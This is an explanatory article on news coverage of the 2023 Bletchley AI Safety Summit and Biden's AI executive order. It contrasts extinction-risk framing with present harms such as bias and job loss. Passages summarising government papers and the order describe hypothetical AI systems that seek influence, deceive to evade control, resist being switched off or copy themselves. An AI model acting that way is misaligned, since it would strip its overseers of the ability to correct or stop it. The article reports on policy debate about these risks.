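# Existential risk and present harms in news coverage of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

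## The summit, the two kinds of risk and how news frames work

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first global summit on AI safety convened by a government. In the days around it, politicians, company heads, campaigners and academics gave reporters two accounts of the danger. One was that AI might some day cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, and the other was that it was already doing harm through biased software, lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation. Many people believed both, but the two accounts competed for newspapers' lead stories and for time on the summit's short agenda.

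### What the summit was about

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the summit. His officials wanted a small meeting and limited it to around 100 participants, according to the UK government's introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The government's list of confirmed attendees had 27 other governments (including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya), 40 companies and industry bodies (including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta), 46 universities, research institutes and civil-society groups, and seven multilateral organisations.

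The summit's official subject was "frontier AI", by which the government meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and its rivals. Officials narrowed the subject further to two dangers. One was misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting as people intend. They wrote that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or mass automation, but that other international forums and national policies could deal with these better.

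There was a case for dividing the work between the summit and existing international bodies. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that nine of the countries at Bletchley Park, including China and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. A new meeting could include them. But leaving bias to the existing bodies meant leaving it to groups that those nine countries did not belong to.

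The summit's scope was also less clear-cut than it looked. In the same introduction, officials defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI in general, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. In the UK government's programme, one of the first day's four roundtables on risk covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. A reporter could fairly describe the summit as a meeting about extreme dangers, or as one that also gave some time to everyday ones.

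The main events of the week were these:

- 26 October: Sunak speaks on the risks of AI at the Royal Society in London.
- 30 October: President Joe Biden issues an executive order on AI in Washington.
- During the summit week: Civil-society groups, most of them without an invitation to Bletchley Park, meet at the British Library in London.
- 1 November: The summit opens and the governments present agree to the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of AI. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament later put the number of signatories at 28. In the afternoon Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, speaks at the American embassy in London.
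- 2 November: Sunak meets a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. After the summit closes, he holds a public conversation with Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X and of the AI company xAI.

### Extinction, catastrophe and present harm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the usual AI example, engineers build a system more capable than they are, it pursues a goal they never intended, and they can no longer switch it off.

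A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, which need not threaten all of humanity. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a more contagious virus and released it, the virus might kill millions of people and leave billions alive.

Present harms are the harms that AI systems already cause. One example is police arresting the wrong man because facial-recognition software matched his face to a picture of someone else.

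"Existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad an outcome would be, while "present" describes when it happens, so the terms do not form a single scale. Weapons and hacking therefore fit awkwardly. If a terrorist uses AI to make a virus, the deaths are intended and no one has lost control of the AI, but this is not an everyday harm like a wrongful arrest either. Cyberattacks are even harder to place because they were already partly a present harm. The chairs of the summit's roundtables agreed that models of GPT-4's class made attacks "slightly easier" for people with little skill (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023).

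Speakers that week sorted these cases differently. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with chemical and biological weapons, then moved to terrorism, and then to cyberattacks, which he listed with disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He brought up extinction only afterwards, when he turned to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI. Six days later Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons as her examples of what people call the "existential threats of AI", and did not mention loss of control. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’* followed her usage, presenting "existential" fears to its readers as fears of cyberattacks and bioweapons.

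Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described three groups at Bletchley Park in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. "Doomers" feared extinction, and optimists thought the downsides fairly mild. Between them were the "securo-pragmatists", including Martin, who saw a series of separate, manageable problems. He thought that bias and disinformation had already arrived, and that larger cyberattacks and easier access to bioweapons were coming. Because each problem needs its own remedy, he doubted that "AI safety" is a single thing. Martin's years of work on cyberattacks may incline him to think the middle of the range matters most, but his grouping includes cases that a two-way split leaves out.

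Even the summit's own documents used "existential" inconsistently. The chair of the roundtable on loss of control reported that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that nobody could rule one out from future models that were "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". By that wording, deliberate harm, such as a terrorist's use of a virus, can also count as an existential risk. The roundtable on society used the word differently, concluding that frontier AI posed an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights. Counting how often newspapers printed "existential" that week would therefore not, by itself, show which danger the articles described.

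### Frames and agendas

Framing a story means choosing what it is about, including who is at risk. In a 1993 definition that researchers still use, the political scientist Robert Entman wrote that a frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Reporters can frame a story without printing anything false, and two reporters working from the same facts can leave readers with different ideas of who should do what.

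Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the theory in a 1972 paper, for which they had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the answers with the issues emphasised in the news available in the town, and the two rankings were almost the same. This did not show whether the coverage had shaped voters' priorities or reflected them. In the 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed that question with experiments in which they showed people television newscasts edited to emphasise one problem. The viewers came to rate that problem as more important.

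A statement that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023, and that Sunak quoted in his speech, shows both effects. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word sentence, which said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" and put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 people who had signed included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

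The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message", and that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. In Entman's terms, the signatories had supplied a problem but left out the cause and the treatment, so reporters had to find those themselves.

Roose's (2023) New York Times article, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, presented the signatories as expert witnesses. In its headline, the danger comes from the technology, and the executives have noticed it. Later in the article, Roose noted how odd it was for them to warn against something they were racing to build, and described Altman's proposals for regulation. Six days later, IT Brew, a trade publication for technology staff, published *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering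 in risk of extinction* (2023). It covered the same event with the same quotation, but its headline made the chief executives the cause of the danger. Readers might want governments to listen to the executives after seeing the first headline, but ask why the executives don't stop after seeing the second.

A third article, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), questioned the motive behind the warning. Its headline resembled the one in New York, but the article cited the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" is good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

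Although their frames differ, all of these articles put extinction in front of their readers. In agenda-setting terms, a hostile article may do nearly as much as a respectful one to make readers think that extinction is the main question, even while it persuades them that the people raising it are insincere.

The statement also reached newspapers whose coverage of AI had already become more anxious. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a 2024 analysis of the language of AI coverage, found that the share of sentences about warning was much larger after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Unexplained mentions of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" had also become more common. These phrases could refer to almost any of the dangers described above, so whoever gives the next example has considerable influence over how readers understand them.

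### How the camps had formed

By the middle of 2023, the people supplying the examples came mostly from two research traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the "safety" tradition to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines exceeded human intelligence. The "ethics" tradition grew out of work on fairness and accountability. The two traditions disagree about what is to blame for AI's harms as well as when those harms occur. Safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified goal, where the machine does what its makers asked for but not what they wanted. Ethics researchers look for the cause in institutions that build old inequalities into software and then apply it to large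 numbers of people.

The dispute had already become public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories, including Musk, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation. The first research they cited in support was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and one other colleague.

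*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), objected that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and companies. It called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

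The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement, said it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling across the world. The widely quoted 22-word statement did not include this point.

Some groups explicitly argued for both causes. On 25 October, the day before Sunak's speech, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, the body behind the March letter, wrote to leading members of the US Congress. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) called for a federal licensing system and rejected the "false choice" between documented harms and possible catastrophes. The practical argument for this position, according to a commentary in Lawfare, is that rules against immediate harms give lawmakers something to amend when new dangers appear.

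The depth of the division depends on how it is measured. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers used terms from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade some 3,500 papers on how far each engaged with the other side. Over 95% did not engage substantially, and only 32 papers attacked the other side directly. Both studies cover research, not journalism, and include work from well after 2023. Still, they suggest that open conflict of the kind reporters found in the two letters was unusual, and that most researchers kept to their own work. The guest list for Bletchley Park included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work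 on present harms, along with the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

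## Sunak's warning of extinction and the dispute over whom it served

British ministers were talking about losing control of AI well before Sunak's speech of 26 October. In September Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that the summit would protect "humanity's future" by countering the risk of "losing control of the machines" (LBC, *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, 2023). A week before the speech, Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (2023) that Sunak wanted other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". Reporters had good reason to expect a frightening speech, but the papers that officials released alongside it were much more cautious.

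### The papers behind the speech

*Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that UK government officials wrote for the summit's participants, was broader than the summit's official scope. It had a long section on harms to society, including false information, disruption to jobs and discrimination, before the sections on misuse and loss of control. The outside reviewers included Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in May, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the claims made for AI. Officials said the paper did not represent government policy or the reviewers' views.

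They described two ways people might lose control. In one, organisations gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or work better than staff. The economy comes to depend on the systems, and taking the decisions back becomes very expensive. Nobody has to intend this, and it doesn't require a superintelligent machine.

In the other, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would have to be disposed to do so, either because somebody had instructed it to or because it had acquired a goal its developers never intended. It would also have to be able to succeed while people tried to stop it. Officials saw early signs of some relevant abilities in the models of 2023, such as manipulation and help with hacking, but thought these abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk"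 and recorded the objection that attention to it distracts from present harms.

The gradual version starts with products already in use. Officials cited recommendation algorithms that increase people's consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. They called these systems misaligned, safety researchers' term for machines that pursue something other than what people want. They also wrote that discrimination by a biased model can count as "a kind of alignment problem". If that is right, some present harms and some extreme ones have the same technical cause, and research on one may help with the other. This was the paper's most useful idea for reconciling the two camps, but Sunak left it out of his speech.

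The UK government's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), drew on interviews and other work with more than 50 experts. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, though many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. To pose one, a model would have to outpace attempts to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The experts' estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

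Officials also published a security assessment that covered only the period to 2025. They judged that, over that period, generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", a line Agence France-Presse quoted in a story in the Manila Bulletin (2023).

### The speech and the headlines

Sunak said at the Royal Society that these reports gave "a stark warning". He said that "there is even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", through what people sometimes call superintelligence, and then quoted the May statement on extinction.

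Sunak hedged the warning heavily. He said the danger would arise in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and was not something people "need to be losing sleep over right now". He did not want to be "alarmist", and he acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he raised it anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning about it.

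Sunak's proposals were modest compared with the risk of extinction he had warned of. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, since companies should not be "marking their own homework", and he would ask other countries to join an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But he would not "rush to regulate", asking how ministers could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Much of the rest of the speech was about investment, better public services and new medical treatments.

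Two of the headlines that followed were about loss of control, and each article left out part of Sunak's reassurance. HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* had his remark about sleep directly under the headline, but quoted his sentence on losing control without its opening words about unlikely and extreme cases. A CNBC story, which NBC Philadelphia (2023) carried under a similar headline, kept those words but left out the remark about sleep.

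Other editors chose different subjects:

- **Global priorities:** LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) took its headline from the comparison with pandemics and war, and its first sentence was about extinction.
- **The role of government:** Reuters led on Sunak's claim for the state in Lincoln Daily News' *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*.
- **Work:** McGrath's *Sunak* (2023), in The Independent, had a headline about his remark that AI "doesn't just automate and take people's jobs". The socialist daily's version was Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023).
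- **Risks and benefits together:** The BBC's story, which appeared in Fiji as FBC News' *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023), set the dangers against AI's potential. It included the remarks about sleep and alarmism, and a complaint from Gina Neff of Cambridge University that "the concerns that most people care about are not on the table".
- **Sunak himself:** Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested to readers of The Spectator that "Dr Doom" would be an apt nickname for him.

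None of these headlines included how unlikely Sunak thought the worst case was, but most did not mention extinction or loss of control at all. *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, in the trade magazine Computer Weekly, came closest to his emphasis, opening with the message that the risks were serious but "nothing to lose sleep over". These articles are too few to describe the whole press, but they show that editors did not have to lead with the most alarming sentence.

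### Warnings from scientists

Reporters could find many similar warnings from people outside politics. On 24 October, two days before the speech, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers released a short paper called "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a later article on the extinction debate, quotes its warning of "an irreversible loss of human control". The researchers also wrote about social injustice, mass manipulation and surveillance, so the paper did not belong wholly to the extinction side of the debate. They wanted governments to make developers legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

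A week later, on the eve of the summit, Chinese and Western scientists published a joint statement from a meeting at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire. They included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also a Turing Award winner. The scientists saw a serious risk of future systems escaping human control altogether. They recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and repeated the demand for a third of research budgets.

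The joint statement had obvious appeal for news editors because scientists from rival powers were agreeing about a danger to everyone. It also matters to the argument that broke out that week over who stood to gain from such warnings, because a professor in Beijing had little reason to help an American company win a licence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On 29 October Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a long reply on X to Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. In the central passage, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

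Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In this case, the leading companies would persuade a government that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The government might then require a licence to build it, or forbid developers to publish their models for anyone to use. OpenAI and Google can afford the lawyers, security staff and testing that a licence requires, but a start-up or a university laboratory can't, so the rules would remove competitors even if they also made AI safer.

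LeCun's main worry was that regulation would kill open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then "control people's entire digital diet". He accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, a milder accusation than he made against the executives. His theory holds even if the scientists sincerely believe their warnings.

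He had allies in the industry. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, called licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, said before the summit that he hoped the "'Terminator'-scenario discourse" would not dominate it. He promised to push for discussion of practical, near-term harms instead, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, compared the clamour over AI to the "moral panic" about video games in the 1980s.

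*Data Policy Digest*, the newsletter of the campaign group Connected by Data, includes the Guardian's headline on Clegg's remark beside another from the same paper, "How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business". By then the capture story had become a news frame of its own, which presented the companies as the cause of the problem. Futurism kept the language of losing control, but used it to report LeCun's view that powerful companies taking control of AI's future were a far bigger threat.

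Many campaigners also thought that extinction talk served the companies, but for nearly the opposite reason to LeCun, who feared that it would produce too many rules. Unions and rights groups, including those behind an open letter to Sunak that week, wanted more attention to workers and communities whom AI was already affecting. Some saw the summit's narrow scope as a takeover of AI safety by "powerful corporate interests", in the words of CSIS. In their view, companies benefit when ministers worry about a machine that does not exist yet and leave the products already on sale alone. A politician persuaded by LeCun might drop a plan for licences, whereas the campaigners' argument might lead to a law on automated hiring.

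In September, Politico described how people with ties to the effective altruism movement had influenced Sunak's AI plans. In October it reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, whose main funder was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had connections to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics told Politico that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards extinction risk and promote licensing rules that suited those companies. The institute that placed the fellows denied promoting particular policies.

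### How well the charge stands up

LeCun offered a motive and a prediction but cited no specific draft law or lobbying document. He could have cited some public evidence. Altman had asked the US Senate in May for an agency to license the most capable models. DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the summit, as CNBC noted in a story on NBC Chicago's website.

The UK government itself provided better evidence in its Annex A paper, which pointed out that many experts who claimed artificial general intelligence was imminent had a commercial interest in it. To attract investment, companies needed people to see their models as powerful, and this was "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Officials also warned that the makers of a few closed models might gain disproportionate influence over their own regulation. That same week,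 Sunak gave the developers' warnings as a reason for taking the risk seriously, even though his own officials had supplied grounds for discounting those warnings.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that the accusation was preposterous, and told CNBC that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He thought it important to begin discussing rules for superintelligent AI early, since the consequences of leaving it too late could be grim. His denial is weak evidence, but there are stronger reasons to doubt that companies had manufactured the fear. Writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worrying about extinction before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton had left Google in May so that he could speak more freely. The companies also had little reason to arrange the October paper, since its demands for a third of research budgets and for legal liability would have been expensive for them.

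The critics also had commercial interests. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had released its Llama 2 model as open source in July, and that opponents feared bad actors would use it. Rules against open models would therefore have hurt Meta, which employed LeCun and Clegg, more than its main rivals. Cohere benefited if customers thought of AI as useful office software. Executives on both sides tended to make arguments that week that suited their companies, so their motives cannot show which side was right about the danger.

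Government action is a better test, and in Britain it counts against LeCun's version. Sunak proposed no licences and no ban on open models, so there was no new rule for anyone to turn to their advantage. The campaigners' version fits better, because Sunak warned of extinction but put no new legal duties on the companies' products. Even so, the warning probably didn't cause the restraint. His government had already chosen light regulation in a white paper in March, and he defended it in the speech as a matter of principle, saying that Britain believed in innovation.

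LeCun's theory may apply better to later events and other countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) described the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lobbying for regulation. It made the same point about a complex certification process, which these companies could afford and start-ups would struggle with. Critics still described capture as something they feared might happen. A rule can favour large companies and also reduce a real danger, so showing that they benefit would not show that the rule is bad.

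### Clifford's answer

On the summit's opening day, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise it as Sunak's representative, tried to dismiss the division between existential risk and present harms. "The 'short term, long term' distinction is very often overblown," he told reporters, in remarks that Bloomberg published. He said the summit was about next year's models.

Headlines had also dropped Clifford's qualifications earlier in the year. He had said in a television interview that people could already use AI to create recipes for bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks. Some newspapers reported the interview as a prediction that AI might kill many humans within two years, and Clifford responded that those headlines did not reflect his views, according to the engineering institution IET.

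Clifford gave his reasoning a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much, and even their makers could not predict what these models would be able to do. He reasoned that if one of them could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, a catastrophic risk was only months away.

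Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, put some of the blame on journalists. He said the split between civil-society groups concerned with the present and technical organisations concerned with extinction had been "massively oversold". He said the groups on the guest list did not divide that way, and that the companies did plenty of work on bias. Clifford added that one presentation to the summit's roundtables had been about social harms. It showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when a user's questions suggested the user was working class.

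Clifford was largely right about timing. Bioweapons and cyberattacks did not require superintelligence, so calling them "long-term" was misleading. His answer is less convincing as a response to what Sunak and Dowden had said. They had talked about extinction and humanity's future, so reporters could reasonably conclude that the meeting was about more than the next year's software.

The dispute was about which harms should come first, as well as about dates. Clifford conceded to the MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries still disagreed about how far bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues. Ciaran Martin told Bloomberg during the summit that nearly everyone accepted the need to work on both kinds of harm, but afterwards he wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government of a "very polite but fundamental disagreement". Tegmark thought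 the debate was "starting to melt away", but he gave a tactical reason: people worried about extinction had realised that they needed campaigners against immediate harms as allies.

Nine companies voluntarily promised to let governments examine their next models before release. The agreement gave lower priority to present harms. Clifford said the tests were for "the most extreme risks", and the promise did not cover the kind of class bias that the summit's own demonstration had shown.

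## The US executive order of 30 October 2023

Four days after Sunak's speech, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. Biden could direct departments and use powers Congress had already granted, but he could not make new law, and a later president could cancel the order without Congress.

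Biden's 36-page order covered bias and job losses, which British officials had left to other forums, as well as biological weapons and models that escape human control. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, compared AI policy to a decathlon, "where we don't get to pick and choose which events we do", in Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*.

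### Reporting duties and biosecurity

The strictest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models". The full text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. In the order's three examples, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, might find and exploit software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, or might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Sunak had warned of the same loss of control, though the order does not use the word "extinction".

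Nobody can observe a model's abilities before it exists, so the drafters also set a temporary threshold based on computing power. The rules covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable in theory of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in under twelve days.

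To compel companies to report, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents had recently invoked during the pandemic and a shortage of baby formula. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring three kinds of information from developers:

- their plans for training these models, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded them
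- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and "self-replication" (a model making copies of itself).

Biden described these duties as stronger than they were. At the signing he said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). The order let officials see test results but not stop a release, and it did not require the kind of licence that LeCun's allies feared. On open models, LeCun's main concern, Biden asked only for a public consultation and a report.

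The reporting duties also had no immediate effect on products in use. A senior official told reporters the threshold was so high that it probably "will not catch any system currently on the market". The Washington Post quoted the remark in its story on the signing, which the Indianapolis Business Journal carried as *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet*.

The order used research funding to promote screening of synthetic DNA purchases. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and a terrorist might try to order the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening orders and customers. Suppliers did not have to adopt it, but agencies that funded life-science research would require their researchers to buy only from suppliers that had. Biden also told the Department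 of Homeland Security to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of biological risks.

### Civil rights, work, health and privacy

Other sections of the order dealt with harms that AI was already causing. These were some of the main instructions:

| Area | What Biden ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | The attorney general reports on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting | 365 days |
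| Housing | The housing department issues guidance on software that screens tenants | 180 days |
| Hiring | The Labor Department issues guidance to federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software | 365 days |
| Working conditions | The Labor Department publishes best practices for employers on job losses, pay and the monitoring of staff | 180 days |
| Health care | The health department sets up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI, including harm from bias | 365 days |
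| Privacy | The White House budget office examines the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers | None |

Most of this was guidance and research. The order did not change the legal duties of a landlord who used a biased screening program, although the guidance might make those duties clearer. Biden could not order independent regulators to act, so he "encouraged" them to use their powers to protect consumers from fraud and discrimination. He had to ask Congress to pass a law for stronger privacy rules.

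Biden had more control over the government's own software. The budget office was to set minimum safeguards for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. These would include, where appropriate, checking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and letting them appeal unfavourable decisions to a human. The drafters took some of the safeguards from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published a year earlier. Axios' *AI executive order expected Monday* (2023) reported that dozens of organisations and lawmakers had been pressing Biden to make agencies follow that document.

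The order addressed both kinds of risk, but differently. Its compulsory duties on AI developers concerned extreme dangers from models that did not exist yet. For present harms, it placed firm duties on federal agencies and mostly gave private companies advice. Work on the extreme dangers also tended to be due first. In *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press story (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an unnamed official said that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines. That was broadly true, though the Justice Department also had only 90 days to bring together the heads of the federal civil-rights offices.

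Some measures are hard to place on either side. The section on "safety and security" included labels for AI-generated content and research into stopping AI from producing child sexual abuse material and fake sexual images of real people. Both measures addressed present harms that the drafters treated as safety problems, so a headline about "AI safety" could refer to those harms as well as to weapons.

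### What the news stories led with

Journalists wrote many of their first stories without the full text of the order. They had the White House's summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which began with safety tests and weapons before turning to privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Biden's speech also began with safety, so a reporter following either in order would reach the largest models first.

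The headlines were mostly about the scale of the action. The New York Times wrote of the "first regulations" on AI and the Post of the "most expansive regulatory attempt yet", while Bloomberg Law ran *Biden Signs Sweeping Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In Britain, the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety* adapted a White House boast. None of these headlines named a particular danger, so readers learned the order's purpose from the articles' opening sentences.

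Those openings varied a good deal. *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Sanger and Kang, 2023), in the New York Times, began with tests to ensure that AI could not help produce biological or nuclear weapons. *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are* (Zahn, 2023), from ABC News, led with "devastating weapons" and "supercharged cyberattacks". The BBC began with the duty to share safety results, and NPR, in a story on Michigan Public's site (2023), began with new standards for safety tests.

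Other outlets put people's everyday interests first or gave them equal weight. The Post's report of the signing listed bias and lost jobs before national security. *Joe Biden signs executive order aimed at curbing AI risks* (2023), from the South African site BusinessLIVE, named consumers, workers and minority groups before national security. After the signing, the Associated Press' *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* (2023) paired national security with consumer rights. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) described the order's aim as protecting Americans from misuses of AI such as privacy violations, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

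The Times and the Post nearly contradicted each other. In the Times, Sanger and Kang wrote that the order was aimed at the most advanced future systems and "largely does not address the immediate threats of existing chatbots", such as disinformation about Ukraine, Gaza or the coming election. This fairly describes the reporting duties, and the measures on fake content were mostly studies and guidance. But the order as a whole covered more than that, and Sanger and Kang mentioned its measures on jobs and discrimination later in the same story.

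Biden's aides gave reporters material for stories about either existential risk or present harms. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and been alarmed by software that can clone a voice from three seconds of sound. Reed also said that at Camp David he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that the president "saw plenty more to worry about". Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil-rights groups had put significant pressure on the White House to deal with AI's "real-world harms".

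### The Washington Post's contrast between London and Washington

On 31 October, the day before the summit, the Post published an article that ITPro Today reprinted as *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The headline continued "Doom Is on the Agenda". According to the article, the summit had exposed "diverging priorities". Sunak had focused his rhetoric on "doomsday scenarios", while the White House had focused its efforts on "tangible problems", with an order meant to stop AI from worsening bias, displacing workers and undermining national security.

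The Post reported two explanations for Sunak's emphasis. Many researchers and campaigners suspected him of courting technology companies. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, repeated the official argument for leaving other risks to bodies such as the G7.

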